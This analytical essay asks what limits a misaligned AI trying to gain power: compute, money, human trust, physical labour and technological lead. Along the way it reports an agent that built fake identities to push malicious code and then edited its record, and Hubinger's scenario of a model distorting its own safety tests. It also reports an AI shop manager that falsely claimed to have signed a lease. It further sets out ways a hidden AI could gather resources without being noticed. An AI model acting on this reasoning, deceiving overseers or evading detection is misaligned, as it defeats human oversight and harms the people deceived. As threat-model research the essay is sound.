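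What Q measures also matters. If every chip is in use, the AI is limited by a shortage of compute. If sellers have spare chips but refuse to rent them to the AI because they don't trust it, a good reference might help it more than a new data centre would.

### Training in secret

Alexey Turchin's forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* explains why an escaped AI might have particular trouble getting enough compute to improve itself. Accumulating resources makes the AI easier to notice and takes time away from self-improvement. The AI could alternate between hiding, improving and accumulating, but this would be slower than working openly, and the AI would be competing with AI projects that don't have to hide.

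Waiting could put an AI at a disadvantage. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if an AI kept the same 500 H100s while it hid for a year, its share of the world's computing power would fall by about 70 per cent.

A reader replied that large training runs aren't hard to keep secret, because nobody outside small AI companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines knows the details of those companies' runs. Turchin called this a good point but said the data centres presumably know who their customers are.

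Data centres are hard to hide. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, describes how Epoch AI finds them through building permits and satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. But satellite pictures can't show which customer is using the chips or what for, so an AI could train a model inside a well-known data centre without anyone outside noticing.

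Turchin's answer therefore seems the more important half of the exchange. SSI and Thinking Machines can keep their methods secret because their suppliers know who they are and have no reason to turn them away. A hidden AI would also have to hide its identity from a supplier that is about to commit tens of thousands of chips to it for months. Renting a few machines from a company with thousands of small customers would be much easier, but those machines would only let the AI run more copies of itself.

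An AI might be able to improve without a huge training run by finding more efficient ways to use the hardware it has, and such gains could change its position completely. Without them, access to compute is likely to be the main limit on an AI that depends on training a better model and has hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. For an AI with the same aim and $1 million a month, the limit would be money, because sellers would offer far more compute than it could afford.

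Access to compute can also limit a well-funded AI that doesn't want to train models, if few suppliers will deal with it. Whether or not the AI wants to train models, the limit is strongest over months. Over several years, it could pay for new data centres and power plants, if somebody were willing to build them for it.

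## When does human trust limit an AI more than money does?

An AI that is good at persuasion may be able to win over suppliers who refuse to deal with it, but persuasion changes what someone believes or does once. Many plans need people to trust the AI enough to rely on it for months and let it make decisions unsupervised.

Trust can give an AI several things that a payment alone usually doesn't.

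| What trust gives | Example | Why a payment may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Office | A director signs contracts for a company | Other people have to recognise the appointment |
| Command | Staff follow an instruction without asking why | The AI would have to bargain over every instruction |
| Credentials | An engineer holds a licence or an administrator's login | The issuer wants to know who the applicant is |
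| Discretion | A client lets an adviser decide alone | The client can still check every decision |
| Loyalty under pressure | A partner stays silent when investigators call | Somebody else can offer more, or threaten worse |

A bribe can buy one signature from an official, but it doesn't make him loyal, and it gives him something to confess later. The risk of exposure grows as a plan involves more people. If ten people each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is 35 per cent.

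### What one conversation can do

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

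| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

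The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that the other side had lied had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

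In a single conversation, then, making false claims may do the AI very little harm. A business partner has more time to discover them. If the AI promises a delivery that never comes, even a partner who is bad at spotting lies can see that and stop dealing with it.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

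That is a striking result against professionals, but an AI that had to pay people to listen would lose money. The experimenters paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £2 in participants' time, to raise 21 pence. Outside an experiment, the AI would need people to give it their attention for free.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

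An AI could try to make the effect last by talking to people repeatedly. At the running cost of $3.60 an hour assumed earlier, a 14-minute conversation costs 84 cents. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would work, because the experiments didn't test them.

The participants had agreed to take part, were talking to strangers and could lose at most £1. The experimenters didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A company considering a year's contract with an unknown agent has more to lose and more time to investigate. It may also ask who the agent is before reading any of its arguments, as sellers of large amounts of computing power increasingly have to. The results are good evidence that an AI can get many people to agree to something small, but much weaker evidence about whether those people would still be cooperating with it a year later.

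### A maintainer who said no

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade somebody whose job was to check its work. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

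In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created several fake identities to press for approval. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

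The agent lacked the maintainer's trust, and it's hard to see how a larger budget would have helped. The maintainer wasn't selling approval, and an unexplained offer of cash would probably have made them more careful. Instead, the agent tried to do without trust by using fake identities to imitate a group of people who already had it. Such identities cost almost nothing to create, so a recommendation from a new account with no history carries little weight. Another agent left accounts behind for later agents, and some of them used the accounts. Over a longer period, agents might use shared accounts to build the kind of record that a maintainer respects.

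One refusal doesn't show that people usually catch such attempts. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because the agent was trying to complete a test. Still, unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, the maintainer could read the code, and a good argument for accepting the code didn't make it safe.

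### Whether intelligence is enough

A more intelligent agent might have written code that looked innocent. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), doubts that intelligence would generally be enough to gain power. She compares a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water with an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American can do more because he draws on knowledge other people have accumulated and lives in a society that lets him trade, work and own things, not because he is cleverer.

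An AI can read much of that knowledge. But a person's power also depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and people may not give an AI the same opportunities. For example, if an AI's owners keep its earnings, it can work for years without becoming richer. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness as advantages that intelligence doesn't automatically bring. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

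She also argues that AIs have a particular disadvantage as employees. Nobody can yet verify their values, so an employer may prefer a slightly less capable person or a simpler tool. Suppose an AI would save a firm $50,000 a year compared with hiring a person, but the firm thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it will cause a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the firm turns it down. Even an honest AI would have to convince the firm that the risk was below 0.5 per cent to get the job.

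One reply to Grace is that developers will keep building more capable systems, so a later AI will be able to overpower people even if a slightly superhuman one can't. That may be right, although people may also get better at controlling AIs, perhaps with help from other AIs. But a later system's abilities don't help a human-level AI that needs a supplier's trust this year.

AIs might cooperate with one another instead of relying on people. Human coups often fail because the plotters can't count on each other. Copies of the same model have much more in common than a group of generals, so they would find it easier to keep a conspiracy together. Trust among the copies could reduce the number of human allies they needed, but they would still need people for anything that only people can authorise.

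AIs may never have to ask for power. Humans could hand over one decision after another for convenience, until people still owned everything on paper but had trouble getting the results they wanted. Similarly, in the world Grace describes, people are suspicious of AIs and don't let them own property, but the AIs speak so persuasively that there is a constant risk of people willingly giving them power. Trust is a strong limit only while people remain cautious, and the persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that they will.

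### Buying trust

Money can overcome some distrust. Suppose the AI in the example left a $5 million deposit that the firm could keep if things went wrong. The firm's possible loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, and its expected loss from $100,000 to $50,000. The firm would then break even, because it would also save $50,000 by using the AI. An AI with $5 million to spare could therefore get the job, but an otherwise identical AI with $1 million could not, partly because it lacks the money for the deposit.

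An AI could also pay a person to act for it, like the broker in the earlier example. The sellers could then trust the broker instead of the AI, but the AI would have to trust the broker not to keep its money. A human customer could sue him, while an AI with no legal identity would have to find another person to sue for it, or rely on the broker wanting more business.

A salary has a similar weakness. A higher salary gives a worker more reason to stay and do a good job, but someone who works for the AI only for the pay has no reason to protect it when investigators offer a reward or a rival pays more. A reputation for paying on time is probably the most useful form of trust that money can help to build, but it also takes time.

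Large payments can also reduce trust. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, tested how people respond to offers that seem inexplicably generous. In one experiment, a stranger offered people a free cookie, and 39.4 per cent ate it. When he also offered to pay them $2 for eating it, only 20.5 per cent did. When asked to imagine the situation, people were also less willing to let a stranger into their building or accept a ride from the airport if the stranger offered them $100. They suspected robbery, kidnapping or some other hidden danger, which Vonasch and colleagues call a "phantom cost".

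The effect occurs only when people expect the other side to act in its own interest, the offer seems to go against that interest, and there is no obvious reason for it. Business deals often meet the first condition, and an anonymous AI that offers five times the normal rate would meet the other two. According to the British Psychological Society's *Overly good deals put us off*, people rejected a job when the pay became extremely high, but they were more willing to accept an offer that seemed too generous if it came with an explanation. A persuasive AI can supply one, which can make its money more useful.

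People may be less suspicious of machines. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 people to imagine buying a used car worth $30,000 from a person or a robot. The seller asked for either $29,900 or, without explanation, $5,000. The $5,000 price made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the dealership's manager, but also more likely to buy. It multiplied the odds of a purchase by 2.8 for a human seller and by 7.5 for a robot.

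The robot probably did better with the low price because people thought it had little interest in the outcome. They rated its self-interest at 2.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the human seller. Sellers that made their own decisions seemed more self-interested than closely supervised ones and aroused more suspicion. An AI known to be acting for itself might therefore lose much of this advantage. The purchases were also imaginary, and a buyer spending $5,000 of real money might think harder about the missing explanation.

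A deposit can also fail by making the firm suspicious. Suppose the firm wonders why an AI would offer $5 million to get an ordinary job, and raises its estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 2. Even with the deposit, the expected loss is now $100,000 a year, so the firm refuses again. The AI would have to raise its deposit to $7.5 million, which might look even stranger. Past some point, a bigger offer makes fewer people willing to accept it, so money can no longer substitute for trust.

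### An AI that already has a job

All these difficulties apply to an outsider. An AI that a company or government already uses may be highly trusted from the start. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (Hubinger, 2024) describes two ways in which a misaligned AI might abuse that trust. In one, an AI company uses its model to run safety experiments, including tests of whether the model itself is misaligned, and the model distorts the results so that the company doesn't correct the model's goals. In the other, a model that government employees use as a virtual co-worker passes secrets to a rival country.

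The model needs to plan, understand its situation, behave consistently across many copies and avoid suspicion. It doesn't need money in either story, because its employer already pays for the computing power and gives it access. It doesn't need to be especially persuasive either. Hubinger thinks employees who use a model every day could easily give it information they shouldn't, and might dismiss an improper request from it as a mistake.

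Another $1 million would not help such an AI. A secret bank account might even hurt it by giving investigators something to find. The main limit is how much the AI can do without losing its position. Hubinger suggests that once tests show a model is capable of this kind of sabotage, the company should restrict even its own use of the model until the company can make a convincing case that the use is safe. This would reduce the model's access even if it had done nothing wrong.

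In what he presents as rough personal thoughts, Hubinger expects most of the direct danger of a takeover to come from more intelligent systems. But he thinks the decisive mistake may happen earlier, when people rely on human-level AI to do much of the safety research. If so, an AI could influence its successors' goals without spending any money.

Trust of this kind is hard to use elsewhere. Permission to run experiments doesn't let a model lease a warehouse, and the model loses that permission if it leaves the organisation. A misaligned AI that can achieve its goal inside the organisation may therefore never be short of money, while one that needs its own property could lack both money and trust as soon as it left.

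### How persuasive is persuasive enough?

The earlier invented example can show when the main limit on an AI outside any organisation moves from trust to money. Each unit of progress cost $3,200 and needed two counterparties, so an AI with $1 million a month needs 625 counterparties to spend it all. Until it has that many, trust limits it more than money does.

Suppose the AI approaches n possible counterparties a month, a share q of them agree to deal with it, and it loses a share d of its counterparties each month. The total settles where the gains equal the losses:

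counterparties = n × q ÷ d

The table shows what share of people or firms must agree before money becomes the limit, if the AI approaches 1,000 of them a month.

| Share of counterparties lost each month | Share that must agree, budget of $1 million | Share that must agree, budget of $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 47% |
| 100% (everyone deals with it once) | 63% | 94% |

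Halving the rate at which an AI loses counterparties helps it as much as doubling the rate at which it wins them over. An AI that keeps 95 per cent of its counterparties from month to month can be a fairly poor persuader and still be limited by money before trust, but one that nobody deals with twice has to be extraordinarily persuasive. A richer AI also needs to be more persuasive before money becomes its limit, because it has more to spend.

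The persuasion experiments give some idea of q but almost none of d. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. If 48 per cent of suppliers agreed to deal with an AI, the AI would reach the money limit in every row except the last. But changing an opinion in a survey is much easier than signing a contract, so the share of suppliers who agreed would probably be far lower.

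The calculation also treats counterparties as interchangeable, which is wrong for a plan that depends on one particular official or maintainer.

Even a very persuasive AI needs time to build up enough counterparties. Suppose 25 per cent of those it approaches agree, it loses 20 per cent of its counterparties each month, and its total eventually settles at 1,250, twice the number it needs for a budget of $1 million. Starting from nothing, it would have 250 in the first month and 610 in the third. Trust would limit it for those three months, and money from the fourth. If a scandal then drove everyone away, it would have to start again, however much cash it had left.

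## When does physical action limit an AI more than money does?

An AI without a body can pay people to do physical tasks, such as carrying a box. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have often warned that this could make such an AI dangerous. If hiring always works, money limits the AI more than its lack of a body does.

A start-up called RentAHuman runs a website where AI agents hire people. An agent searches a list of workers by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays once the person has done it, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Semafor mentions more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

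Delivering beer is close to the ideal job for an AI to hire people to do. It's routine, so almost anyone nearby can do it. It's legal, so the AI doesn't need a worker who will keep a secret. The same person doesn't have to come back the next day, and a photo is enough to check the work. An AI that can't find enough people for a job like this can usually attract more by raising the pay. In the earlier invented example, doubling the wage to $60 an hour brought in as many workers as the AI wanted.

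Workers aren't always as plentiful as they look, however. RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, but Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed over 70,000. A $40 job to collect a package attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. Since money and applicants were available, the job probably lacked someone to choose an applicant and make sure the work got done.

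### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a much longer test. Andon Labs, which also ran the vending machines described earlier, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. According to bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Luna also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review.

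Luna held about 20 job interviews by video call, with its camera off, and rejected some applicants because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. For these jobs, being able to call and pay people was a fairly good substitute for having a body.

Andon Labs handled the parts that required a legal person. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and formally employed the workers with guaranteed pay. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, although the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The experiment shows that an AI can find and direct workers when a company handles the legal steps for it. An AI without such a company would first have to find people willing to deal with it.

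Managing employees was harder than hiring them. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

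More money would hardly have helped. Luna could watch the shop through security cameras and had a rule about lateness, but didn't connect the two. A newer model didn't solve the problem either. Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 when the firing happened, according to the lab's announcement in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*. In July it was running on Claude Fable 5 when an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

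The lab calls the firing "a single event" in a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One shop is too little evidence to conclude that AIs can't manage people. Still, the shop had not made a profit by August. Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone costs about $250 a day, even when the shop opens late.

### Seeing the report instead of the work

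Luna had cameras, but an AI that hires strangers for odd jobs usually sees only what they send it. A worker who skipped the job can send the same message as one who did it.

Economists have a standard way to think about this problem. Suppose doing a job honestly costs the worker c in time and effort, the AI offers to pay w, and it has a probability q of catching a false report, in which case it pays nothing. An honest worker gains w − c. A worker who sends a false report gains (1 − q) × w on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

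w ≥ c ÷ q

The table uses invented detection rates for a job that costs the worker $60 in time and effort.

| What the AI can check | Chance of catching a false report | Lowest pay that makes honesty worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Live video of the finished job | 90% | $67 |
| One photo | 50% | $120 |
| A written report | 20% | $300 |
| Almost nothing | 5% | $1,200 |

With $1 million a month, the AI could pay for 15,000 of these jobs in the first row but only 833 in the last. An AI that supervises workers poorly can therefore run short of money, because it has to pay them much more to keep them honest. A stranger might also find $1,200 for a $60 job suspicious, like the people in the earlier experiments who turned down generous offers. The prospect of regular work would lower the necessary pay, since a worker caught cheating would also lose future jobs.

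High pay also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If an electrician wires a wall badly but believes the work is good, the AI may pay for it and discover the fault only when the power fails. The AI could pay a second electrician to inspect the work, but the inspection will be less reliable if someone has already plastered over the wiring.

Mistakes can also start with the AI. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona, another Andon Labs agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café in Stockholm that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The mistake cost little, and Mona learned about it because people who worked there every day told it. A person hired for ten minutes to receive the delivery might have signed for the eggs without mentioning the problem.

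### Skill that is hard to put into words

An AI might try to hire inexperienced people and provide the expertise itself. Some skills are hard to teach this way because much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning it is easier to show or practise than to explain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models could help beginners with physical laboratory work.

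The experimenters randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no technical help from the staff. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

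That difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people worse. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect or a substantial benefit. People with the models also tended to get through more of the steps, even when they didn't finish.

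The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is stronger evidence against a very large average benefit than against a modest one.

Participants with access to the models could upload photos to them, but 40 per cent never did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show movements that are hard to describe in writing. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected people as they worked might do better. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help.

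The results don't rule out a simpler solution, hiring somebody who already has the skill. An AI that needs a welder can offer a welder's wage, so money is the limit again. Physical skill remains the limit if qualified people are very rare, already have better work or would refuse the job once they understood it. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to get supplies or set anything up.

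### Work that money can't hurry or hide

Even excellent workers need time. Suppose a building takes 12 months with one crew. Four of those months go to steps that extra workers can't shorten, such as waiting for an inspection or for concrete to harden, and the other eight contain work that several crews can share equally. With k crews, the project takes

months = 4 + 8 ÷ k

A second crew cuts construction time from 12 months to eight. Four crews finish in six months and eight crews in five, but no number of crews can finish in less than four months. An AI that needs the building next month can't get it from this project at any price. It could buy a finished building instead if a suitable one exists, so construction time limits the AI most when nobody has built what it needs.

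Shortages of equipment and large computing clusters cause similar delays. The AI might outbid another customer for one machine, but getting a factory's whole output this way would be much harder.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. An AI that has to hide its purpose can't freely advertise for workers, invite inspectors or ask a bank for a loan to speed things up, as an honest company can. Each additional crew also adds people who might wonder what the building is for. The AI could limit what each worker knows, but workers who don't understand the whole job are less likely to notice a mistake like the 120 eggs.

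Some physical systems aren't for sale. The 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from the American research organisation RAND, examined three ways in which AI might contribute to human extinction: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately harmful changes to the climate). According to The Sociable's summary, the report concluded that AI at the time was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

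An AI may not be able to buy access to critical systems. Governments don't sell control of their nuclear weapons, so an AI with a billion dollars might be no closer to controlling them than one with a thousand. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction wouldn't be easy. An AI that needed electricity and working computers would also have to maintain power stations and servers without the people who do so now.

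Causing human extinction is much harder than gaining power. An AI that wants more servers needs builders and electricians, who already sell their work to anyone who can pay. RAND's conditions therefore support the view that physical access limits the most destructive plans, but they have little bearing on an AI that only wants to own a warehouse.

### When more intelligence stops helping

An AI with too few workers or robots could try to use them more efficiently. Penn Today quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording's example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person could probably do it faster, but moving the books by hand still takes some minimum time.

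Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, P, which includes machines and manual work, and an intelligence part, I, which includes anything people or AIs can do remotely. Total output, Y, is

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the physical part. The exponent ρ determines how easily one part can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution introduced earlier is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ equal to −⅔.

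Because ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks as intelligence grows, from 1 when I is 1 to 0.01 when I is 1,000. The second term in the brackets almost disappears, so output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. If τ is ½, a value chosen here for illustration, the ceiling is about 2.83 × P.

| Intelligence, I | Output when P = 1 | Output when P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 3.64 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 5.08 |
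| 1,000 | 2.79 | 5.52 |
| No limit | 2.83 | 5.66 |

When P is 1, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than doubles output, but the increase from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 5 per cent. At 100 units of intelligence, doubling the physical part raises output by 92 per cent. An AI in this position should spend its next dollar on machines or workers rather than on more copies of itself.

The ceiling applies to the economy as a whole, where somebody has to build more machines before P can rise. A single AI can increase its own P by hiring workers or buying existing machines. If the model is right, money could therefore be very valuable to a small AI with plenty of intelligence, because it buys the P the AI lacks. Physical production becomes the limit when the AI is so rich that it would have to expand the world's supply, or when it can't buy the machines or hire the workers it needs.

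The world's supply of physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, grows slowly. Kording and Marinescu report that the capital used in American production grew 3.4 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024, doubling about every 21 years. Meanwhile, the price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months. If both trends continued, extra intelligence would soon be much cheaper than the physical means to carry out an AI's plans.

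These results depend heavily on the elasticity of 0.6 between physical work and intelligence. Nobody has measured it directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. If the elasticity were 2, the AI with 1,000 units of intelligence and one unit of P would produce 266 units of output instead of 2.79, and output would have no ceiling.

They also point out that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, even though computers were improving much faster. That fits their model. But the computers of the 1990s couldn't plan a building project or phone a painter, so the comparison may understate what human-level AI could do with existing workers.

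Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output then grows in proportion to computing power. The model describes the long run and doesn't estimate how long an AI would have to wait for machines that can do the physical work.

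### Buying robots instead of hiring people

Restrepo's assumption holds only if computers can control machines that do physical work. If such machines were for sale, an AI with enough money could buy them, which would reduce its need for workers and overcome much of its physical weakness.

Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, measured in 2015 dollars. The estimates date from 2021, so the figures for the last few years are projections. On these estimates, the price falls by about 5 per cent a year on average, and the decline has been slowing.

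A $20,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $2 an hour, and a $100,000 robot costs $10, before electricity, repairs and installation. Both are well below the $30 wage in the earlier example, so the price of a robot can't be the main reason people still do most physical work. A robot arm fixed to a factory floor can cheaply weld the same part all day, but it can't collect a package across town. The AI may also have to pay people to design the workspace and install the arm first.

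General physical work needs robots that can move around and handle unfamiliar objects. In *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (May 2025), Sexton judged that such robots were developing more gradually than chatbots, despite considerable investment. He lists spatial reasoning and physical dexterity among the skills they still needed. RAND Corporation's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) predicts that the benefits of advanced robots will outweigh the risks in many contexts, but warns that combining highly mobile, dexterous robots with artificial general intelligence could create serious vulnerabilities.

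Besides changing the AI's wage bill, such robots would let it watch the work through their cameras instead of relying on a worker's report. A robot also wouldn't quit after learning what a building was for. But Luna's experience suggests that the AI would still have to remember what it had asked for and notice when something went wrong.

Owning robots wouldn't make the AI fully independent either. Robots break down, and until other robots can repair them, people have to bring spare parts and do the repairs. A manufacturer that can disable its robots remotely could also stop the work, even if the AI had paid for them in full.

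Automated factories could reduce these problems, especially if they could make more robots. An AI could then turn money into physical capacity much faster than the economy has in the past. But it would first have to buy a factory or have one built, and the building in the earlier example takes at least four months to put up, however many crews the AI can afford.

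## What changes if the AI has a decisive technological lead?

An AI without a technological lead has to buy the same chips and robots as everyone else, at the same prices. One that was far enough ahead could design better ones and might need little money at first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the strongest form of this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world. Its owner could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

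A highly capable AI doesn't always have a decisive technological lead. Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that the copies of one AI could together be far more productive than humanity while different companies and governments controlled them. No single party would then be ahead of the rest.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in the same reading group, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Programming better than any living person would not be enough. The table adds what each superpower would do for an AI that is short of money.

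| Superpower | What Bostrom thinks it is for | Effect on a shortage of money |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Can produce the other five, but uses compute |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Makes each dollar go further |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support | Brings gifts and unpaid help |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Replaces purchases while the theft lasts |
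| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance, space transport | Turns a small sum into products nobody else can make |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Ends the shortage directly |

One superpower can lead to another. A reader of the post observed that an AI with the research superpower and basic business skills would also be economically productive. An AI with plenty of money and only ordinary social skills could hire human researchers to make it more intelligent.

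Economic productivity alone may be less useful to an AI than it looks, because an AI that can't defend its fortune keeps it only as long as people allow. Another reader imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it collected a large part of the world's wealth. Someone replied that people would close the stock markets before they let one trader dominate them.

### Enough money to start

The research superpower matters so much because an inventor can earn a higher profit margin than its competitors. Suppose a component costs every manufacturer $100 to make, and competition keeps its price at $105. An AI with the same technology as its competitors spends $10,000 to make 100 components and sells them for $10,500. A second AI, which has found a way to make the component for $10, spends the same amount to make 1,000 and sells them at $95 each, for $95,000.

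If both reinvest everything, the inventor has about $81 million after four rounds. The AI at parity has $12,155 by then and needs about 185 rounds in total to reach $81 million. Starting with $100,000 instead of $10,000 would let the AI at parity reach that amount 47 rounds sooner, but the inventor only about one round sooner.

The inventor still needs its first $10,000. It also has to find customers for about 857,000 components in the fourth round, and its rivals must not have copied the method by then. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a guest contribution to Grace's post, doubts that a small group could usually keep such an advantage. New technologies normally spread, and the rest of the world does more research than the group can. A technology is also more useful when more people use it, so its owner usually does better to sell or lease it than to keep it to itself.

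Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive, equivalent to a team with $10 trillion, to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks a jump that large is conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, an AI with $1 million a month would have to become more than 800,000 times as productive.

A reader objected that an AI wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, because it might only need to match the world's armies, or it could steal wealth faster than other people created it. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a very productive firm was more likely to have its property taken by force than to start taking other people's.

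An AI with a large enough lead could avoid some of these problems by making things for its own use. Money measures only what people trade. The reader who disagreed with Christiano also gave the example of someone who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only their own, so the local economy doesn't grow. Similarly, an AI that could design and make all its equipment might become very powerful while its bank balance hardly changed.

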